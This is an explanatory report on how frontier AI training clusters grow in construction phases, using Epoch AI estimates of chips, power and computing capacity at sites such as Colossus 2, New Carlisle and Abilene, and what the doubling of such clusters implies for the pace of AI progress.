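# How AI training clusters grow in phases, and what doubling one implies for the pace of AI progress

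## What a training cluster is and what doubling one means

A training cluster is a large group of specialized chips that work together to produce one AI model. The companies behind the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, keep enlarging their clusters because more computation during training has generally yielded more capable models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, finds that the record for computing capacity at one location has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The effect of a doubling on the models depends on which quantity doubled and how the developer uses the extra capacity.

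### Chips, clusters and sites

The chips are accelerators, which are processors built to multiply large tables of numbers, most of the computation in training. Nvidia sells the most familiar kind, the GPU. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Because the chips must exchange results constantly, engineers pack them tightly into racks. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

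A cluster is a set of accelerators networked so that they can all work on one training run. A site is one campus of data center buildings with its power supply. Companies usually build a site in phases, each a block of buildings, power equipment and chips that they switch on as a unit. For a small installation, "cluster" and "site" refer to the same thing, but at the current scale they often don't.

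One site can hold several clusters and serve several users. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, the company's securities filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 chips, a second of 110,000, and an expansion of at least 220,000. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which matches those figures to satellite images, lists three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor. PYMNTS's *SpaceX IPO Filing Ties 93% of $28.5 Trillion Market to AI* reports that, according to the same filing, the parent company SpaceX is building "the world's largest coherent supercomputer". That claim is about a cluster, so an estimate of the whole site's capacity cannot confirm it.

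A cluster can also be larger than a site. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had a million Trainium2 chips in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi by October 2025. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and in its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* a Microsoft manager describes the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job". OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, according to Lockwood's *multicluster training*, but those clusters were not necessarily on distant campuses. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still considered training across campuses uncommon, and knew of demonstrations only below the largest scale. The record for the largest site is therefore best read as a rough ceiling on the computing power one location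 could put into one run, not as a measurement of any run.

### Chips, H100-equivalents and megawatts

When a company says it has doubled a cluster, it may mean the number of chips, their combined speed or the electricity supply.

Counting chips is simple but misleading, since chips differ so much. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the standard accelerator of the early boom. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds up the peak speed of all the chips at a site and divides by the peak speed of one H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. (Numbers stored in eight binary digits are coarse but fast to multiply, and Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use them.)

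The same data center may be described as 145 or 200 megawatts (MW), depending on what the figure includes. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone need up to 70 MW. They sit eight to a server with ordinary processors and memory, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts each server at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 128 MW for the cluster. Network switches and management machines add another 14%, bringing the IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment, to about 145 MW. Epoch AI's default assumption is that cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 20% at companies such as Google and Amazon and 40% elsewhere, so the total facility power is between 174 and 204 MW. These figures are capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

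Suppose the owner keeps the 145 MW of IT power and replaces the chips. A Blackwell GPU in the GB200 system is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, based on NVIDIA's specifications. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, is equivalent to about 8.8 H100s, based on the 8-bit speed NVIDIA gives, and NVIDIA says that 100 MW can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs. The table combines these figures with Epoch AI's power estimate for the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2.

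| Chips in the building | Number of chips | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | The same, on 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | about 67,000 | about 169,000 | about 169,000 |
| Rubin | about 58,000 | about 510,000 | about 235,000 |

The chip count falls by more than 40%, the power stays the same, and the computing capacity rises fivefold. If the training run needs the more precise 16-bit numbers, capacity rises only by a factor of 2.4, because Nvidia improved Rubin's low-precision arithmetic much more than the rest. The Rubin row uses Nvidia's own figures for a well-tuned installation, so real sites may fall short of it.

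The two largest sites also rank differently by power and by computing capacity. In November 2026, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most IT power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts that site's computing capacity at about 818,000 H100-equivalents, less than the 1,112,000 at Colossus 2. New Carlisle has more than a million chips and Colossus 2 has about 440,000, but the Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle each have only about two thirds of the computing capacity of an H100. New Carlisle's lead in power is uncertain, because the gap is 10% and Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

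Growth rates differ for the same reason. The doubling time in months is 12 times the logarithm of 2, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Record computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year, so it has doubled every seven months (12 × 0.693 / 1.194). Record power capacity has doubled only every ten months, or grown about 2.3× a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of the difference, roughly 1.4× a year, comes from chips that do more arithmetic per watt.

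### From chips to training compute

What goes into a model is an amount of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is a speed.) The total for one model is its training compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the standard way to estimate it from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training

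Utilization is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%. Utilization is this low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, but notes that this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. Training runs rarely use it. Without sparsity, the peak speed is half as high, or 989 trillion FLOP/s, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* hardware guide.

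Take 100,000 H100s at that speed, 40% utilization and 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

At 30% utilization the total would be 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50% it would be 4.3 × 10^26. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI). If the cluster in this example trained using 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, its total would double.

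A second method calculates training compute from the size of the model and its training text. For a language model of the usual design, training compute is about 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. So 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model with a trillion parameters on 57 trillion tokens. With twice the compute, a developer could double the parameters, double the text, or increase both by about 40%.

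### What a developer can do with twice the chips

Training has several stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A later stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, which also requires accelerators.

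Now suppose the cluster in the example grows to 200,000 H100s and utilization holds at 40%, which is not guaranteed on a larger network. The developer has roughly four options:

- Train for the same 100 days and put 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP into one model.
- Train the original model in 50 days.
- Train two models of the original size side by side.
- Leave the main run alone and spend the new capacity on small experiments and on serving users. Over 100 days the extra chips could run a hundred experiments, each 1% the size of the main run.

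Only the first option puts more compute into a single model. The second produces the same model sooner. The third might give a developer two products, or a backup if one run fails. The fourth doesn't directly affect the model in training, but researchers use experiments to find better methods for later models, and paying users help fund the next phase of construction.

Developers mix these uses, sometimes within a day. Albergotti reports that most of Project Rainier's chips were serving users in October 2025. Anthropic trained on some of them in the evening and paused training during the day, when demand rose. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as a range of workloads, including pretraining, RL and generating artificial training data, which the company moves among its sites to keep the chips busy. For an outside observer, a site doubling in size is therefore weak evidence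 that a training run has doubled too. Satellite images show cooling equipment and generators, but not how the chips are split between research, final training runs and inference.

### Measures of a better model

The most direct measure is loss, the average error of a model's text predictions. Loss falls smoothly enough with added compute that researchers fit formulas known as scaling laws to it. But few users care about prediction error itself, and a small drop in loss can come with a large change in what a model can do, or almost none.

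Other measures are based on how well models perform tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI (2025) derives from many benchmarks. It puts easy tests that every new model passes on the same scale as hard tests that every old model fails. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated chance of success. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

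AI models improve through algorithmic progress as well as better hardware. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods and data that reach the same result with less computation. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying physical training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a developer doubles the physical compute of a run and adopts methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. Any comparison between a new model and the last one should consider both factors, because the models almost never differ in compute alone.

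### Higher capability and faster progress

People often confuse how much doubling a cluster adds to capability with whether it changes how fast capability rises.

Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of training compute adds five points to some score. If a developer doubles its cluster once, uses all of it for a larger run and then stops building, the next model gains five points and hardware adds nothing after that. If the developer keeps doubling its cluster every seven months, and its training runs grow in step, hardware adds about 8.6 points a year. That annual figure already includes each new phase of construction, so adding another five points for the newest phase would count it twice.

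Hardware would speed up progress only if the doublings came closer together or each one produced more progress than the last. Otherwise, any acceleration has to come from algorithmic progress, which could happen if a larger cluster lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods sooner. A scaling law cannot show whether this happens, because it describes how a model changes when compute grows and the methods stay fixed.

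## Construction records: how the largest sites grow in phases

More hardware speeds up AI progress only if the doublings come closer together, so the dates when the largest sites doubled matter as much as their size. Owners rarely publish those dates. Most of the public evidence comes from an Epoch AI database, which covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power at the end of November 2026.

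### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

Epoch AI's researchers learn of a site from news reports, permits or company announcements, and then buy satellite images of it. From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse except for its cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and its substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat and the owner has to install enough cooling to remove it.

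Using specifications for hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI fitted a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate for the site is then:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Dividing by the overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry counts every 3 gallons a minute as one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, so this flow implies 212 MW.

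A cooling unit's real capacity can be half or twice the prediction, depending on how the owner runs it, although the model's estimates have stayed between 77% and 118% of the reference figure where Epoch AI had one. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. The researchers first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which use outside air for cooling and have no visible fans.

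Permits and company statements fill some of these gaps. An owner needs an air permit for diesel generators or gas turbines, and the application often gives their number and size and sometimes the blueprints. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six independent indications of total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power requires knowing which type of chip it uses. Sometimes the owner discloses this, as SpaceXAI did for Colossus 2 in its securities filing. Otherwise Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For sites that have held the record, Epoch AI expects its computing estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and its dates to be within three months. For other sites, the margins are a factor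 of 1.5 and six months.

The dates are imprecise because high-resolution images arrive irregularly and a finished building may stand empty. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a completed roof and a working building, and allows more time if it can't see cooling or power equipment. Company announcements don't resolve the uncertainty because some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when the first cluster is online.

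On December 3, 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The researchers look for the largest sites first, and many of the missing ones are small, so the gaps affect the record less than they otherwise would. Epoch AI still thinks it has probably missed at least one record-holder, perhaps outside the United States.

### How fast the record has grown

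The seven-month doubling time comes from a line that Epoch AI fitted in June 2026 to ten successive records, starting in August 2024. To see how much measurement error matters, Epoch AI shifted the sizes and dates at random 1,000 times and refitted the line each time. The middle 90% of the results showed growth of 2.3× to 5.1× a year, which means doubling every ten months to every five months.

Newer data match the central estimate. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents on September 2, 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 at the end of November 2026. That is growth of 14.75× in 2.24 years, or again 3.3× a year.

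*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for the years before. It covers 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, an estimated 10–20% of all capacity, and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Performance grew 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6× a year, so each contributed about half of that growth. Power and hardware cost both doubled roughly every year.

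The fall in the estimated doubling time from nine months to seven may not reflect faster growth, because Pilz and colleagues track the ten fastest systems and Epoch AI only the single largest site. Company-owned systems, which now hold all the records, grew 2.7× a year even in the older data, and both 2.5× and 2.7× lie inside Epoch AI's range. However, if the record had grown 2.5× a year from the 200,000 H100-equivalents of February 2025, it would have reached about 1.02 million in November 2026. Colossus 2 has about 45% more than that, a bigger gap than the usual error in the estimate. A modest speed-up in hardware growth is therefore plausible, but one site that happens to be larger than the others is weak evidence for it.

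Power has grown more slowly than computing. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power doubles every ten months, which implies that computing per watt grows about 1.4× a year (3.3 ÷ 2.3). Pilz and colleagues measured 1.34× a year across their leading systems. Colossus 1 began with 719 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Colossus 2 now has 1,184, a gain of 1.25× a year. The 1.4× estimate is the least reliable, because it comes from dividing one noisy growth rate by another and the two records sometimes belong to different sites. On all three estimates, most of the growth in computing came from installing more power and the rest from better chips.

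### What a phase consists of

Builders clear the land, put up a shell and a roof, install generators and cooling, connect the power, and then fill the halls with racks and network them. How much they build at one time depends on the design. At Abilene, each block is one or two large buildings, each with about 50,000 GPUs and 103 MW of IT power. Amazon's New Carlisle site opens in groups of two to seven buildings of roughly 60 MW each. At Colossus 2, each block is a cluster of 110,000 GPUs or more with its own arrays of cooling fans. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio uses sets of six weatherproof tents, and each set has its own power plant.

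Developers build in phases partly because finished buildings can start earning revenue or training models while others are still under construction. The first building at Abilene ran for 13 months before the last two opened. Based on the dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, opening buildings as they were finished gave OpenAI as much work before the campus was complete as the full campus could do in about 140 days.

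Power also tends to arrive in blocks. When the first building at Abilene opened, the campus had a 200 MW substation, enough for two buildings, and the 1 GW substation for the rest was not yet complete. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* reports that in late August 2026, twelve tents in the northern part of the Prometheus site looked finished but stood idle because their power plants weren't running.

Later halls can also hold newer chips. When SpaceXAI added 30,000 Blackwell GPUs to the 200,000 older chips at Colossus 1, it increased the number of chips by 15% and the computing capacity by 38%. Amazon plans a similar step at New Carlisle. The existing buildings hold Trainium2 chips, but Epoch AI assumes the next fourteen will hold Trainium3, which would give them about a third more computing capacity per megawatt.

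Finally, a company that builds in phases can change its plans. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene. By June 2026, the database listed Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user.

### Phase by phase at the largest sites

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for four sites, with totals for the whole site after each step.

| Site | Date | What the owner added | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) |
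|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Aug 2024 | first chips | 25,000 | 35 |
| | Sep 2024 | rest of the first 100,000 | 100,000 | 139 |
| | Feb 2025 | 100,000 more (H100 and H200) | 200,000 | 278 |
| | Jul 2025 | 30,000 Blackwell GPUs | 276,000 | 340 |
| Colossus 2 | Oct 2025 | first 110,000 Blackwell GPUs | 278,000 | 239 |
| | Apr 2026 | 110,000 more | 556,000 | 490 |
| | Jun 2026 | at least 220,000 more | 1,112,000 | 946 |
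| | Nov 2026 | further expansion | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle | Jun 2025 | buildings 1–7 | 300,000 | 398 |
| | Dec 2025 | buildings 8–11 | 471,000 | 626 |
| | Mar 2026 | buildings 12–16 | 686,000 | 910 |
| | Oct 2026 | buildings 17–18 | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Abilene | Sep 2025 | building 1 | 127,000 | 103 |
| | Dec 2025 | building 2 | 255,000 | 206 |
| | May 2026 | buildings 3–4 | 509,000 | 412 |
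| | Sep 2026 | buildings 5–6 | 764,000 | 618 |
| | Nov 2026 | buildings 7–8 | 1,019,000 | 824 |

**Colossus 1.** SpaceXAI, then called xAI, saved time by converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis instead of building on bare land. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) puts the construction time at 122 days. A blog post by the vendor Basenor, *xAI Memphis Supercomputer Nears 555,000 GPUs in 2GW AI Arms Race*, gives the same number for the first 100,000 chips and says the company took another 92 days to double the site to 200,000.

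Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives longer build times, with 131 days from the start of work to 100,000 chips and another 168 days to 200,000. It dates the doubling to February 2025, when the company reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. The 92-day figure may refer to installing the chips, and the 168-day figure to getting them into use. The later date is the relevant one for estimating when a larger cluster could first affect a model.

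Capacity can also fall. In September 2025 SpaceXAI was replacing chillers with cooling towers and waiting for a third substation, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents until November.

The phases at Colossus 2 came faster and were larger. Land clearing began in February 2025, and the first cluster was running less than eight months later. According to Epoch AI's dates, the site then doubled in 169 days and again in 70.

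Elon Musk's public statements were well ahead of this timeline. On January 17, 2026, he announced that Colossus 2 was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would reach 1.5 GW in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power at that date and didn't approach a gigawatt until June. Announcements can also combine several sites in one figure. When Musk bought another building beside Colossus 2 in December 2025, the "almost 2 gigawatts" quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) was for the whole company.

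**New Carlisle.** Amazon cleared the first land for this Indiana site in February 2024 and had seven buildings working 16 months later. Because the site has no visible cooling fans, Epoch AI dates its phases mainly from roofs and generators. An independent check comes from the head of Amazon's cloud division, who said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That fits Epoch AI's estimate for the first seven buildings. Computing capacity grew 2.3× between June 2025 and March 2026, then by only a fifth between March and October 2026. Epoch AI expects the next fourteen buildings in March 2028, so the site will probably not grow for about 17 months.

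**Abilene** is the most regular of the four sites, with eight nearly identical buildings. The dates for buildings 5 and 6 are firm because Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors on September 10, 2026, that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. The date for the last two is an extrapolation from how long building 3 took to go from a similar stage of construction to operation.

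Abilene's capacity doubled three times in 13 months, from one building to eight, but the first doubling needed one new building and the last needed four. The campus is now complete, so OpenAI needs other sites for its next doubling. The record for cluster size grows exponentially only because another site, usually a larger one, overtakes each site that stops growing. A developer whose cluster has just doubled in seven months may therefore have to wait much longer for the next doubling, or move to a different campus for it.

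Records for the largest site are provisional, as the revisions to Meta's Prometheus show. In June 2026, Epoch AI credited Prometheus with setting the record twice, at 490,000 H100-equivalents in February and 760,000 in May. The revised history gives it only 419,000 from January until late August. Without those two entries, New Carlisle held the record from December 2025 until Colossus 2 passed it in June 2026. The long-run growth rate hardly changes, since other sites had similar capacity at the time, but which site led in a given month is clearly less certain than the trend.

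### The largest sites at the end of November 2026

In early November, New Carlisle still had more IT power than any other site in Epoch AI's ranking. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 had passed it and led on both measures. The order of the other sites still depends on the measure.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
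| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by computing capacity, because its Trainium2 chips do about a third less arithmetic per megawatt than the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 and Abilene. The other four sites have similar figures in the last column partly because Epoch AI calculates computing capacity from a standard efficiency when it knows only a site's power and likely chip type. The column therefore can't be used to tell whether one owner's site is more efficient than another's.

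### Evidence that the chips are running

A building with a roof, cooling and power may still be half empty or switched off, so Epoch AI looks for indirect signs of activity. Its *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia where the researchers judged one building to be operating in June 2025 because moving fan blades had left colored streaks in the satellite image. In March 2026 they saw water vapor above its cooling towers, which suggested it was still running. Another building had no vapor above its cooling towers in the March image, and a crane still stood over it. They did not count it until two months later, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

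Infrared images are better evidence. On August 31, 2026, a drone filmed six tents at Prometheus, and the roof vents on four were glowing with heat. At the adjacent power plant, turbines with 69% of the capacity were running. Four of six tents is 67%, so the two observations support each other.

Heat shows that the chips are busy, but it doesn't show what they are computing. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, and Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using the chips by June 1. The satellite image from mid-June shows no major change since February apart from some solar panels. Only Anthropic's announcement revealed that the site had passed from one developer to a competitor. A switch from training to serving users would be just as hard to see, and companies have less reason to announce it.

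### The projected pause until late 2027

When Epoch AI published the record trend in June 2026, it expected the trend to stall, with no site having much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Its table listed Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July 2026 and showed no new record until October 2027, when Google's Goodnight site in Texas would reach 2.0 million.

No other site has passed Colossus 2 so far, so the prediction holds as worded. But the plateau in the table lasted only about five months, because Colossus 2 itself grew by a third. At 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, it is almost on the trend line, which reaches about 1.46 million at the end of November. In August, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 1,824,000 in February 2027, when a third building should be complete. About half of that increase was in place by November.

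Epoch AI's older forecasts help show how reliable such projections are. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which proved very close. It also listed five sites likely to reach 1 GW of total facility power that year. The outcomes below are based on Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power, plus its usual allowances for cooling and other overhead, and on its figure of 147 MW per building at Abilene.

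| Site | Forecast for reaching 1 GW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | between April and June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | about 760 MW in November |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | about 810 MW in November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | about November 2026 |

All five were late, three of them by roughly two to four months. The same article put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW at 1 to 3.6 years, with Colossus 2 fastest at a projected 12 months. Colossus 2 actually took 13 to 16 months, New Carlisle about 25, and Abilene about 29. These times are still very short for industrial projects of this size, but a milestone forecast for late 2027 could easily slip into 2028.

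The outlook has worsened since June for the projects that were expected to bring the record back to its trend. Epoch AI then expected a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, developed by QTS, to open with about 990,000 H100-equivalents in mid-November 2026 and reach 3.5 million a year later. At the end of November it wasn't among the five largest sites, all of which had at least 769,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the researchers cut the projection for the finished campus from 3,669,000 to 2,251,000 on October 30 because they concluded that it would hold fewer of Nvidia's coming Rubin chips. In November 2025, Microsoft's Wisconsin campus was due to be complete by September 2027, but Epoch AI now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028.

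If Colossus 2 grows as planned and Goodnight stays on its June schedule, the record will rise from 1.475 million H100-equivalents to about 2.0 million between November 2026 and October 2027. That is growth of about 1.4× in ten months, compared with 2.7× on trend. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana could then reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028, when the trend would give about 5.3 million. A slower year is therefore likely even without further delays, unless an owner expands an existing site faster than Epoch AI expects, as SpaceXAI did in 2026.

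Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint on large sites, and thought that companies might respond by spreading a training run over several locations. A developer that can do this efficiently could keep doubling its training compute even if the largest single site stops growing.

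## Engineering measurements: power, networks and hardware failures at one site

A new phase contributes to a training run only if it has electricity, its chips can exchange data quickly with the rest of the cluster, and the cluster runs long enough between breakdowns to make progress. Building in phases eases the electricity problem because the owner can add power and cooling one block at a time. It does little about communication and breakdowns, which become harder to manage each time the cluster doubles.

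### Electricity and cooling

Neither Colossus site could get enough grid power in time. In July 2024, shortly before Colossus 1's first chips started up, the building had 8 MW of grid power and a substation that could carry at most 50 MW. The first 100,000 chips needed 139 MW. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that the grid also couldn't deliver enough power to Colossus 2 on the company's schedule. So SpaceXAI put gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, and sends the electricity across the state line to Memphis.

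Rented turbines suit a phased build because they come in small units. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted seven in Southaven at 35 MW each, for a total of 245 MW, roughly the IT power of the first cluster. By July 2026, according to Gaffney, Mississippi regulators had counted 69 turbines totaling about 1,775 MW. Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power at the time, so the remaining capacity presumably covered cooling, spare turbines and later phases.

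Renting also avoids some of the wait for new equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* lists transformers, cooling equipment and high-end GPUs among the items in short supply. But rental fleets are small. Solaris Energy Infrastructure owned about 600 MW of turbines in 2025, and roughly 400 MW of that already served SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI also accounted for 67% of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book, and only about 425 MW was still available for new contracts, so a second developer couldn't have rented from Solaris on the same scale. SpaceXAI itself also looked elsewhere, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* describes one result.

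Cooling is easier to add in steps because the owner can install the equipment along with each hall. Racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts are too hot for air alone, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat out of the hall to chillers or cooling towers, which release it. In August 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2. They estimated that these provide about 200 MW of cooling, only enough for the first cluster's 110,000 GPUs.

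Training also causes power swings, because the chips in a training run compute and pause in unison. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, most of the chips' 70 MW load can disappear almost at once when they all wait for data or for a failed machine. A gas turbine can't follow such changes. Batteries can absorb some of them, and by September 2025 SpaceXAI had installed the first Tesla Megapacks (container-sized batteries) near Colossus 2.

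How much damage the power swings have done is uncertain. Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, a blog post summarizing a CNBC report, writes that the load at Colossus ruined gas turbines and forced xAI back to the grid, with turbines and batteries as backup. The post gives no measurements. Meta's use of software to prevent abrupt changes in power draw is better evidence that the problem is real. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, that software added 45 seconds of delay when a failure stopped the whole cluster. Each construction phase that joins the same training run makes the swings larger.

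### Permits and local opposition

Mississippi allowed SpaceXAI to run its turbines for up to a year without air permits because the machines were portable. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued, arguing that the turbines amounted to an unpermitted power plant. The US Department of Justice sided with the company in June and argued that cutting power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security.

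In July the company agreed with the state's environmental regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines as a permanent 1.2 GW plant comes online (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company says removing them will take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*), and that it had shut down 11 by the end of August (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*).

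The legal status of the permanent plant is unsettled. On October 30, a federal judge ruled that its construction had probably violated state air rules even though the regulator allowed it (The Daily Memphian, *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed*). The court also confirmed that the NAACP has standing to sue (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). Less than two weeks later, the state permit board upheld its permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

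Even if the courts let the plant operate, it is too small for the present site. Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW of IT power at the end of November 2026. Cooling and losses add 20–40%, so the site would need about 1,500 to 1,740 MW at full load. Once the temporary turbines are gone, SpaceXAI will need several hundred megawatts from the grid or other generators to run every chip at full speed.

Fines are a much weaker constraint than a court order to switch off turbines would be. Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026) reports that inspectors confirmed in July that SpaceXAI had started building in Southaven without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff. The work affected about 30 acres. The penalty is $25,000 a day, and the company told investors that the total might reach $6.1 million. That would add about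 0.03% to the cost of the $20 billion data center it plans on part of the land.

Building in phases probably increases the risk from opposition, because each new block of land or generators can need another permit and gives opponents another chance to object. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that US voters overwhelmingly rejected data center projects on November 3, 2026. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures in 10 states, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. Chips that are already running can keep running under construction restrictions, but a developer that has built the first half of a campus may not get permission to build the second.

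### How one run uses thousands of chips

A model learns in steps. In each step it makes predictions on a batch of text, and the chips calculate a gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each parameter to reduce the loss. The training software then adjusts all the parameters slightly. The next step starts from the adjusted model, so the chips can't work on different steps at the same time. Engineers have to divide the work within each step, and they usually combine several methods.

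| Method | What each group of chips does | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | runs a full copy of the model (a replica) on its own part of the batch | gradients, once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | holds a few successive layers of the model | intermediate results, at each boundary between groups |
| Tensor parallelism | calculates part of each large multiplication | partial results, within every layer |

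Tensor parallelism needs the fastest connections, because the chips can't continue until the partial results arrive. Pipeline parallelism needs less communication, but some chips sit idle at the start and end of each step while the pipeline fills and drains. The gradients in data parallelism are large, but the chips can send most of them while they are still computing. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta arranges these exchanges. Compared with a message within a rack, it reports that a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone of a building, 15 times as long to reach another zone and 30 times as long to reach another building. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism among neighboring chips and use data parallelism over the longest distances.

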